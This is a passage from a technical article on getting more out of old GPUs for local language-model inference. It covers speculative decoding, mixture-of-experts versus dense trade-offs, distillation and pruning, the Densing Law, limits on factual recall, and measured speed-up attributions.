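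The draft can come from a separate small model. In multi-token prediction, it comes from extra layers that the developers trained together with the main model to predict tokens further ahead. If each drafted token has the same independent chance a of passing, then

expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With three drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, the formula gives 2.95 tokens per pass. A dense model reads the same weights whether it checks one token or four, so this is also the greatest possible speed-up when bandwidth is the limit. An MoE has to read the experts for all four tokens. By the batching formula above, the 35-billion-parameter model would read almost twice as much as for one token, which cancels much of the gain:

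| Acceptance rate | Expected tokens per pass | Greatest speed-up, dense | Greatest speed-up, MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 2.95 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 3.44 | 1.75 |

These figures exclude drafting time. They may be slightly too pessimistic for the MoE, because neighbouring tokens often use some of the same experts.

Measured gains are smaller. When Ollman turned on multi-token prediction with three drafted tokens for the dense Qwen3.6-27B on two RTX 3090s, speed rose 19%, from 43 to 51 tokens per second. The same method slowed the 35-billion-parameter MoE.

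The speedup from speculative decoding also depends on the kind of text, since code is easier to predict than conversation. In *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark*, a forum user describes using a separate method, DFlash, to draft up to 14 tokens at a time for the MoE. The model generated code at 92 to 101 tokens per second with DFlash, but it generated short chat replies at about 44, compared with 60 to 66 without drafting. Opus and Lu expected the extra expert reads to outweigh the gain, so they decided against speculative decoding for their MoE without testing it, which may have been too pessimistic for code.

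### Do old cards have enough spare arithmetic?

A card can check extra tokens almost for free until arithmetic becomes the limit. For a dense model, that happens at about

tokens per pass = crossover × bytes per weight ÷ 2

At four bits, this gives 36 tokens for the V100, 56 for the T4 and 20 for the RTX 3090. For the P40 it gives about 9 in FP32 arithmetic, or more if the kernel uses the card's fast eight-bit instructions. All four cards could check three drafted tokens for a single user. Real kernels reach these limits at fewer tokens, because they must also convert the weights and rarely run at the card's peak speed.

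A server with many users has less spare compute for speculative decoding. If sixteen users each had three drafted tokens to check in addition to the usual one, the V100 would have to process 64 tokens per pass, more than it can handle without slowing down. Speculative decoding therefore suits an old card with a single user, while continuous batching is the better choice when several people share the card.

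1CatAI's V100 fork of vLLM drafts four tokens ahead by default for Qwen3.6-27B. Drafting takes extra memory, and the configuration for four simultaneous requests doesn't fit in the 64 GB of two cards, so it needs four. If generation is unexpectedly slow, 1CatAI advises users to first check how many drafted tokens the model accepts on average.

### Dense models and MoEs on the price frontier

Dense models and MoEs can also be compared by market price. *The Price of Progress* plots the cost of running open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against their error rate, and draws a separate frontier for each type. Each frontier contains the models that no cheaper model of the same type matches in accuracy. As of November 2025, dense models were the most cost-efficient at the lowest prices and accuracy levels. MoEs occupied much of the frontier at moderate and high prices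 and did better at low error rates. The dense models levelled off at an error rate of about 40%.

*The Price of Progress* suggests that experts may need a minimum size to be useful, in which case splitting up a small model gains nothing. Routing and communication between chips also add overhead that affects small models more. But the paper does not attribute the gap between the two frontiers to architecture. The MoEs in the sample are often newer, and better data or training may explain part of their lead.

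The comparison also favours MoEs for a reason that doesn't apply to a single old card. The prices come from companies that can spread a large model over many chips and fill them with requests, which makes the cost of storing unused experts small for each user. Someone with one 16 GB card has to find room for all the experts themselves, so the price frontier is weak evidence of whether an MoE or a dense model is the better choice for that card.

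### New architectures need new kernels

An owner gets these savings only if the runtime has suitable kernels for the card. An MoE model needs a kernel that multiplies many small groups of tokens by different experts' weights in a single launch, preferably with four-bit weights, because separate launches for each expert would leave most of the card idle. 1CatAI supplies such kernels for the V100.

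Gated delta networks are harder to speed up in prefill because each update depends on the one before it. Opus and Lu's kernel processes the prompt token by token, and it took 11.9 of the 37.5 seconds for their 947-token prompt. Rearranging the kernel to use more of the card didn't help. They expect an algorithm that handles chunks of the prompt in parallel to be faster. Speculative decoding needs further changes for these layers, since the runtime has to restore an earlier state when it rejects a draft.

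Both features nevertheless run on old cards. 1CatAI's fork serves Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on V100s, and Kang ran it on Pascal. Latent attention has less support there, because DeepSeek wrote its optimised kernels for Hopper and Blackwell. V100 owners have to use a more general kernel, which may need more memory traffic than you would expect from the small cache.

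## Distillation and better-trained small models, and what they lose

The methods described so far let a card run a larger model, or run a model faster. Developers can also train models to be more capable at the same size. Old cards benefit immediately, because a better-trained model with a familiar architecture needs no new kernels. Distillation is one way to do this, but small models have improved for other reasons too, and they have gained far more in reasoning than in knowledge.

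### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a language model processes a text, and the training software adjusts its weights to give each actual next token a higher probability. Distillation uses a larger model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. In its classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For one position in the text, the loss is

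loss = sum over all tokens v of p_teacher(v) × ln[p_teacher(v) ÷ p_student(v)]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.75 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about 0.088. If the text continued with the first word, ordinary training would only raise that word's probability. From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that the second word was plausible and three times as likely as the third.

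Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, used this method to make three small models from Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. They ran the teacher once over 1.7 trillion tokens of text and stored the 256 highest of its roughly 131,000 probabilities at each position, which took up about 1.5 petabytes. All three students learned from these stored probabilities, with 90% of the loss based on them and 10% on the actual next token. The table compares the students with similar models from other developers, before any instruction training.

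| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Training computation (10²² operations) | Average score on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 0.5B, distilled | 1.7 | 0.2 | 51.8 |
| Apertus 1.5B, distilled | 1.7 | 0.8 | 56.7 |
| Apertus 4B, distilled | 1.7 | 2.0 | 61.5 |
| Apertus 8B, the teacher | 15 | 37 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 6.5 | 52.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 | 5.6 | 58.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11 | 9.9 | 60.9 |

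Running the teacher took another 1.4 × 10²² operations. The whole family therefore took 4.4 × 10²² operations, about 12% of the number used to train the teacher. (The paper's text gives 2.4 × 10²², which doesn't match its table.) The 4B model scored slightly higher than SmolLM3-3B with about a third of the computation, even when its total includes all the operations used to run the teacher.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the students trained only on the most carefully filtered part of the Apertus data, and Panferov and colleagues did not train a model of the same size on the same text without a teacher. Students can also inherit a teacher's weaknesses. After instruction training, the 4B model scored 55.0% on a multilingual instruction-following test, compared with 68.9% for its teacher and 73.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

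A teacher can also repair some of the damage from quantisation. Panferov and colleagues trained quantised versions of their models on about 100 million more tokens to match the original Apertus 8B. The instruction-trained models kept 90% to 104% of their original accuracy on four benchmarks. This extra training uses about one seventeen-thousandth of the text used to train the small models, so a developer can offer versions for cards with little memory without much more training.

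### Learning from written reasoning

Another method trains the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities. The teacher generates solutions to many problems, the developers usually discard those with wrong answers, and the student trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss. The teacher and the student can have different vocabularies, and the developers don't need access to the teacher's weights.

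DeepSeek made distillation popular in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to generate. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

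However, the student trains only on text the teacher generated. Like a quantised model trained on fixed examples, it gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes, so one error can lead to others.

### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers. The teacher calculates how probable each token in an answer was, and training makes the student less likely to produce tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that this limits the build-up of errors and makes it clearer which tokens helped or hurt the answer. In plain reinforcement learning, a long answer often gets only one score at the end.

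The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models:

loss = sum over positions in the student's answer of [sum over tokens v of p_student(v) × ln(p_student(v) ÷ p_teacher(v))]

The order matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher fully. The first loss is high if the student gives a low probability to an output that is likely under the teacher, so the student has to cover all the teacher's likely outputs. The reverse loss is high if the student gives a high probability to an output that is unlikely under the teacher, so a small student can concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs and ignore the rest.

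Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. With 131,000 possible tokens, the teacher's probabilities for one answer of 10,000 tokens take up 2.6 GB at 16 bits. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a compromise that compares only the tokens the student considers most likely. The cheapest version looks only at the token the student actually chose, which then receives the reward

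reward = ln p_teacher(token) − ln p_student(token)

If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token again. The teacher sends back only 10,000 numbers for the whole answer. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), this single-token version was the most common in earlier work, and *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that several recent open models use it. A single token gives a noisier signal than the whole vocabulary, but the noise averages out over many answers.

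Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. That model had already been trained on text from larger models and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. The distillation figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so the method takes little compute only for someone who already has a stronger model.

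### Pruning before distillation

A student can start from a pruned copy of a trained model instead of random weights. Pruning removes the less useful parts of the model, and further training helps it recover lost performance. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes using NVIDIA's Minitron method to make two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with roughly half the parameters. One kept all 32 layers but made them narrower, and the other kept the width but only 16 of the layers. Both were then trained to match the original model's probabilities, on 32 servers with eight H100s each. The version with fewer layers trained on about 94 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3.

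Shrinking a model in one large step does more damage than shrinking it gradually. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that reducing a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and then to 4 billion gave a 12% better score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, than reducing it to 4 billion at once. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a similar approach at the French company Mistral, which pruned and distilled one larger model into versions with 14, 8 and then 3 billion parameters. Mistral found that training on the teacher's probabilities alone worked better than mixing in the ordinary loss, whereas Apertus used a 90/10 mixture.

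In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the inherited weights contribute compared with training for longer, without using a teacher. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters and trained the rest on another 50 billion. They compared the result with models of the same final design trained from random weights on either 50 billion or all 250 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eight benchmarks.

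| What the method removes | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron depth) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Width (Minitron width) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Width (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Layers and width (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Two of every four weights (Wanda) | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
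| Any individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

With equal further training, the pruned model always beat the one trained from scratch, by 4 to 9 points. The advantage shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more parameters, and it had nearly disappeared at 81%. They conclude that longer training from scratch can match or beat pruning when the method removes whole layers or channels, but only the two Minitron methods lost to the longest training from scratch. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA stayed slightly ahead of it.

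The long run from scratch also needed about 38% less computation for the two Minitron designs, because it never trained the larger model. A developer who can download a good large model can skip that stage, though, so pruning saves them a lot of training. Removing layers or channels makes the model smaller on any card, including old ones, while removing two of every four weights can speed it up only on Ampere and later GPUs. Removing individual weights wherever they are least useful gives the highest accuracy but no useful speed-up on ordinary GPUs.

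### The Densing Law

To compare models of different sizes, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, introduced capability density:

capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. A four-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

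It would be too expensive to train reference models of every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the effective size in two steps. They first trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. From these they fitted a formula for the loss on benchmark answers, L, as a function of the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

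Such small models mostly guess on the benchmarks themselves, so the second step uses larger, well-trained models to link the loss to the score S with an S-shaped curve:

S = c ÷ [1 + e^(−γ × (L − l))] + d

The other letters are constants they fit to the data. To find a model's effective size, they use the second formula to convert its score to a loss, then use the first to find the N that would give this loss after training on one trillion tokens.

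They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density at any given time followed an exponential trend:

ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

It therefore doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.0073). Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives figures from the November 2025 journal version, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months. Over a year, the first rate gives 14-fold growth and the second gives 11-fold.

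For the owner of an old card, the law means that the best model of a given size keeps improving on the same hardware. Xiao and colleagues estimate that better chips add little to this trend. If chip performance at a given price doubles every 2.1 years, the largest effective size that a fixed budget can run doubles every 88 days instead of roughly every 100.

The law also implies that the cost of inference should fall exponentially, because a model that gets the same score with half the parameters needs about half the computation and half the memory traffic per token. Xiao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored higher, cost $0.075 in August 2024, about 267 times less. The price fell faster than density rose, which they attribute to better serving software. But these prices are weak evidence for the prediction,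 because the developers have not disclosed the size of either model, and prices also depend on hardware and profit margins.

The growth rate has several weaknesses as a guide to what a card can do. The trend describes the best model at each date, so a typical new model may be well below it. The reference models are tiny, so the effective size of any larger model is an extrapolation. Some developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Density also doesn't account for the length of answers, and a model with half the parameters saves no computation if it needs twice as many tokens to reach the same score. Xiao and colleagues suggest measuring density by the computation used for the whole answer instead.

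### Why small models improved

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion that Meta had cleaned more carefully. Compression seems to have contributed less. When the researchers compared several pruned or distilled models with their larger parents, only Gemma 2 9B was denser. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, a Minitron version of Llama 3.1, and Gemma 2 2B were all less dense.

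This result compares a student with its teacher, so it doesn't show that distillation is useless. The effect of distillation is the difference between the student and a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the compressed models hadn't trained for long enough.

Controlled experiments give better evidence because they change one factor at a time. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* used equal compute to train three four-billion-parameter models, one from random weights, one pruned and then trained normally, and one pruned and then distilled. After pruning, distillation clearly beat ordinary training, even though running the teacher used some of the compute. DeepSeek and Alibaba each compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same starting model, and distillation gave better results in both cases. Xu and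 colleagues separated the benefit of inherited weights from that of longer training.

None of these experiments measures how much of the overall trend comes from distillation, and the categories overlap. A small model trained partly on text that a larger model wrote or rewrote has better data and is also partly distilled. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the teacher, in which case distillation passes some of that benefit to the student. Fully separating these effects would require training commercial-scale models of the same size with and without each ingredient, and developers rarely publish such experiments.

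### Factual recall has hardly improved

Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that density has risen for skills but not for facts. A method for solving equations works for many problems, so better training can teach it to a smaller model. The year a museum opened can't be worked out from anything else, so a model has to store it.

Li wrote 1,400 questions with the help of AI models and public databases, and divided them evenly into seven levels of difficulty. One of the easiest is to name the capital of Norway, and one of the hardest is to name the river that a minor Russian river flows into. Li set the levels by testing six models of increasing size. Each of the first six levels contains the questions that its model answered correctly and all smaller models got wrong, and the seventh contains those that no model answered correctly. Li later removed 89 ambiguous questions.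 A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven levels, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size:

share of correct answers = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

Ten times as many parameters thus add about 16 percentage points. The formula explains 91% of the variation between models, but individual models can differ a lot from it. Using it in reverse to estimate a model's size gives a 90% range of about 0.31 to 3.2 times the estimate.

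Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the Densing Law held for these questions, scores at a fixed size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which isn't statistically different from zero. Even at the top of that range, a model's effective size for factual recall would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 11-fold under the Densing Law. The data are therefore consistent with modest progress on factual recall, but not with gains close to those on reasoning.

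Scores on other tests fit this pattern. At a fixed model size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on reasoning. They rose by 0.58 points a month on MMLU, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, and by 0.03 on SimpleQA, which tests only facts.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9% of the questions in an earlier version of Li's work were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code didn't calculate scores as the paper described. After they corrected these errors, the estimated size of the best closed models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted many of the criticisms and changed the scoring. The size estimates remain unreliable, but the flat trend in recall held in every test, including comparisons within a single developer's models and within a single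 model family.

The earlier version's scoring penalised wrong answers but not refusals, and it also showed no rise over time. This is some evidence that more frequent refusals by newer models are not hiding gains in knowledge, as they could when a refusal scores no better than a mistake.

Sturb and LawrenceC think that Li goes too far in calling the Densing Law falsified, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts. That seems right. The two results are compatible and together suggest that a small model from 2026 can reason like a much larger model from 2023 but knows only roughly as many obscure facts as a 2023 model of its own size.

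### Bits of knowledge per parameter

A physical limit may explain the flat trend. Li cites two estimates of how much a language model can memorise. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found a maximum of about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and colleagues estimated 3.6 bits for models similar to GPT. If each fact contains a certain amount of information, then

parameters needed ≥ number of facts × bits per fact ÷ bits per parameter

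For example, storing one year out of 500 possible years takes about 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter each founding date needs at least 4.5 parameters. Better training can't lower this minimum, although it may free up parameters that a model needed for other things.

The limit doesn't prove that current models are full, because recall also depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. Li found that the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page predicted well whether models knew facts about it. Developers may also remove obscure pages or add more mathematics and code, which would keep recall at a given size flat even if a model could store more facts.

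The table shows what this means for a card with 24 GB of memory, with 4 GB set aside for the KV cache and working space and 20 GB left for weights. It assumes that quantisation doesn't damage recall, and the last column uses Li's formula.

| Bits per weight | Parameters that fit (billions) | Most knowledge at 2 bits per parameter (GB) | Expected share of Li's questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
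| 16 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8.125 | 19.7 | 4.9 | 45% |
| 4.125 | 38.8 | 9.7 | 49% |

The formula gives 72% for a model with a trillion parameters, so that model would miss just over a quarter of the questions, while the best model for this card would miss about half. Individual models can score about 8 points higher or lower. Compression can't close the gap completely. A trillion parameters would fit in 20 GB only at 0.16 bits each. If such a model stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it would hold 250 GB of information, more than twelve times the space available for weights.

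Quantisation may not be harmless at four bits. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that their models kept the full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when quantised to eight bits, but only about 0.7 bits when quantised to four. At that rate, the 38.8-billion-parameter model in the table would hold at most 3.4 GB of knowledge, less than the 4.9 GB of the eight-bit model with half as many parameters. Eight bits would then be better for storing facts, although four bits is usually better for reasoning.

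But their models were small and almost full of facts, so they had little spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. A commercial model may be less full, and quantisation-aware training could preserve more of its facts. Most accuracy tests on quantised models measure reasoning, so they don't show how many facts survive. A better test would put Li's questions to the same large model at 16, eight and four bits.

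### Why total parameters matter for facts

Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall between mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, while active parameters explained only 41%. This is likely because models store many facts in their feed-forward layers, as earlier research found, and an MoE divides those layers into experts. Questions about a bridge and a composer can use different experts, so the model can use all its weights over many questions even though it uses few for each token.

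This favours MoE models on old cards that have enough memory. Li's separate formulas for MoE and dense models predict that an MoE with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters should answer about 51% of the questions, compared with about 48% for a dense model with 35 billion parameters and 32% for one with 3 billion. The MoE should therefore answer at least as many questions as the larger dense model while reading about as many weights per token as the smaller one.

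It also makes deleting experts riskier than it looks. Half of an MoE's experts may contribute little to performance on a reasoning benchmark and still hold facts that the benchmark doesn't test. Li's formula suggests that a model with half as many parameters would score about 5 points lower on the questions, but I know of no one who has checked this on a model with deleted experts.

### Can retrieval supply the facts?

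A model doesn't have to store a fact in its weights if the fact can be looked up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Disk space is cheap, so even a computer with a small old card can hold far more text than any model stores in its weights.

Alex Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 14,000 questions. Larger models were much better at remembering popular facts but only slightly better at remembering rare ones. Small models with retrieval outperformed far larger models without it, though the models' own memory was often good enough for popular facts. These results support using retrieval for questions about rare facts, where small models do worst.

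But retrieval moves the work to prefill, where old cards are weakest. If the passages add 4,000 tokens to the prompt, a dense 27-billion-parameter model needs about 216 trillion more operations, which take at least 1.7 seconds on a V100. An MoE with 3 billion active parameters needs at least 0.2 seconds on the same card. The passages also take up space in the KV cache.

The software must also determine when to search, and it can't rely on a small model to detect gaps in its own knowledge. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer a question from the three hardest levels correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than "I don't know" 89% to 97% of the time. Searching by default avoids this problem but slows every request.

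Retrieval also works best when the question names what to look for. A doctor or engineer often notices a problem because they remember a related case, and a search engine can't find that case until someone thinks to search for it. Longer reasoning is only a partial substitute for stored knowledge. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without a thinking mode and found that thinking raised recall by an average of 2.3 points, with no benefit on the hardest questions. Thinking seems to help a model find what it has stored, but it can't add missing facts.

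### Are distilled models brittle?

A common complaint is that distilled models do well on benchmarks but fail on other work. The best-documented example is the Minitron version of Llama 3.1 with half its layers removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that, even after distillation on 94 billion tokens, this model solved 23.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 15.3% of the programming problems in MBPP+. These results were 49% and 34% of the original model's scores. Multiple-choice tests can miss such damage, as they can with quantisation.

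The example is stronger evidence against removing whole layers than against distillation. It covers only one model, which the developers released without the later training stages that usually improve mathematics and programming. According to the paper, this model differs from the ones tested there in too many ways for a clean comparison.

DeepSeek's distilled models had a different weakness, because training on R1's reasoning didn't transfer its store of facts. R1 answered 70% of Li's questions, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its reasoning answered only 44%, slightly less than the 48% expected for its size. The 70-billion-parameter version, built on Llama, did as well as a typical model with 119 billion parameters. Meta's own Llama models of that size do as well as typical models with about 245 to 294 billion, so the training may have erased some of Llama's facts or made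 the model less able to recall them.

Neither case shows that distilled models are more brittle than other small models. To test this, researchers would have to compare a distilled model with one of the same size trained on similar data without a teacher, using new tasks that neither developer could have prepared for. Until then, someone choosing a model for an old card should test it on their own work, especially if it involves long answers or obscure facts.

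## The contributions compared on the same hardware

Few studies change one factor at a time on the same card, and those that come close rank the factors differently. In tests on an Ampere card, four-bit weights and their kernel contributed most of the speed-up with eight users, while the runtime contributed most with 64. In a study of energy efficiency, better models contributed more than better hardware to gains per watt, but less to gains per joule.

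### Why the gains are hard to separate

When several improvements speed up the same task, their factors multiply. A runtime that doubles the speed and a kernel that triples it make the task six times as fast. Han and Qu express each contribution as a share of the total by taking logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log share = ln(factor) ÷ ln(total factor)

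Factors of 2 and 3 have log shares of 39% and 61%, which add up to 100%.

Each change's share of the speedup depends on which change comes first. Suppose a decode step takes 10 milliseconds, 8 for reading weights and 2 for pauses between kernels. Four-bit weights cut the reading time to 2 milliseconds, and a better runtime removes the pauses. If quantisation comes first, it cuts the step to 4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.5, and the runtime then gives a factor of 2. If the runtime comes first, it gives a factor of only 1.25, and quantisation then gives a factor of 4. The total speedup is a factor of 5 either way, but quantisation's share of the log speedup is 57% in the first order and 86% in the second.

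Gains measured separately may also not multiply when combined. In *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, Waseem and Hassan (2026) tested robot-control models built around language models on four kinds of GPU. On the A10G, an Ampere data-centre card, one model had to respond within 50 milliseconds. Multiplying the separate gains from four-bit weights and from dropping 75% of the image tokens predicted 48.5 milliseconds, but the combination took 59.3. Of 194 such combinations, 52 took over 5.3% longer than predicted, with the worst taking 49% longer, while others were faster than predicted. Dropping tokens changes the shapes of the matrices, so a quantised kernel may run more or less efficiently than before.

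For this reason, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns against multiplying the best results from each category. Its cautious example combines factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2 for serving and 2.5 for models into a roughly eightfold energy saving. The order of compression steps can affect accuracy as well as speed. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that pruning, distillation and quantisation each change the model used in the next step, which changes the best settings for that step.

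Log shares can't be calculated when a model doesn't fit in memory before compression, because its starting speed is zero and the speed-up has no finite value. A comparison therefore has to report separately which models fit and how fast they run.

### Three software stacks on one Ampere card

Han and Qu ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single 24 GB RTX A5000 with three software stacks: Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used model library, with 16-bit weights; vLLM with 16-bit weights; and vLLM with four-bit GPTQ weights and the Marlin kernel. The effects of the two changes can be separated because the first step changes only the runtime and the second changes only the weights and their kernel.

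In the controlled version, every stack always picked the most likely next token, and Transformers could process all 64 requests in one batch. Total throughput rose from 998 tokens per second with Transformers to 1,898 with vLLM, then to 2,574 with four-bit weights. The runtime therefore increased throughput by a factor of 1.90, and the weights and kernel by a further factor of 1.36, for a total of 2.58. On a log scale, the runtime contributed 68% of the gain.

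With fewer users, the result was the opposite:

| Simultaneous users | Tokens per answer | Runtime factor | Four-bit weights and kernel | Total | Runtime's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 1.23 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 19% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 1.55 | 2.33 | 3.60 | 34% |
| 16 | 256 | 1.37 | 2.26 | 3.10 | 28% |
| 32 | 256 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 2.90 | 43% |
| 64 | 256 | 1.90 | 1.36 | 2.58 | 68% |

Han and Qu hypothesize that with eight users, reading the weights takes up most of each step, so smaller weights help a lot. With 64 users, the same read serves 64 tokens, and attention, cache traffic and scheduling take a larger share of the time. They did not profile the three stacks to confirm this, but it is consistent with the limits of batching. They also did not test with only one user, though the trend suggests that four-bit weights would matter at least as much in that case as with eight.

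An earlier, less careful comparison gave a total speedup of 10.62 times instead of 2.58, with factors of 7.56 from the runtime and 1.40 from the weights and kernel. In it, Transformers ran behind a server that processed at most eight requests at once, while vLLM could process all 64. The stacks also chose tokens differently, though this probably mattered little. From the earlier comparison to the later one, the fastest stack's speed barely changed (2,559 to 2,574 tokens per second), but the slowest stack's rose from 241 to 998. Most of the apparent tenfold gain therefore came from a poor baseline, although the gain is real for anyone using that server.

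The same experiments show how much the order of changes can matter. On the slow server, Han and Qu also tried four-bit weights with an ordinary kernel. With 64 users, speed fell from 241 to 205 tokens per second, so quantisation alone had a negative log share. Switching to vLLM and Marlin then increased speed by a factor of 12.5, but this changed both the runtime and the kernel. No measurement separates the effect of the four-bit format from that of its kernel, and the two may be inseparable in practice because the format saves time only with a suitable kernel.

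The runtime factor also combines several changes, including continuous batching, paged memory and vLLM's faster attention kernels. Han and Qu describe their split as bookkeeping and don't claim that the parts act independently. They repeated the second step with two other models of about seven billion parameters, and the factor of 1.36 changed by at most 1.5%. But all the tests used one type of card, and the ten prompts were about 12 tokens each, so the results give almost no information about prefill.

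### What the extra capacity is worth

The fourfold gain in users from four-bit weights comes from tests on the slow server. The 16-bit model handled 64 users, but with 96 it failed every request in all three runs. The four-bit model completed every request with 256 users, the most that Han and Qu tried. The true ratio could be somewhat lower or much higher than 256 to 64, because the 16-bit model's limit is between 64 and 96 users and the tests did not reach the four-bit model's limit.

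With vLLM and Marlin, going from 64 users to 256 raised total speed only from about 2,570 tokens per second to 2,670, so each user's share fell from about 40 tokens per second to 10. On the slow server, 256 users got less than one token per second each. The extra memory is most useful when many people need modest speed, and it helps only if the rest of the software is fast enough to serve them.

Buying more old cards was less effective than compressing the model. When Han and Qu split the four-bit model across four A5000s, total speed rose by a factor of only 1.37 to 1.58. Judging by a profiler trace, coordination between the cards probably caused most of the shortfall with 64 users, and a faster link between them made little difference. Running four separate copies of the model was faster than splitting it with 32 or more users, and with 64 users it reached 2.3 times the speed of one card.

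### Intelligence per Watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, compared models and hardware over a longer period. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters on about a million questions, half of them from real conversations with ChatGPT and most of the rest from a set of reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it at least as good as the answer of a much larger model. Each accelerator handled one question at a time. Their main measure is

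intelligence per watt = average success rate ÷ average power in watts

For each year, they paired the best local model with a leading local accelerator. The 2023 accelerator was the Quadro RTX 6000, a Turing workstation card with 24 GB of memory and 672 GB/s of bandwidth.

| Year | Model | Accelerator | Success rate | Intelligence per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
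| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

They also report that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions, but this figure assumes the user sends each question to whichever model turns out to answer it best. The best single model answered about 71%. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on about 89% of the chat questions but only 65% of the harder reasoning problems.

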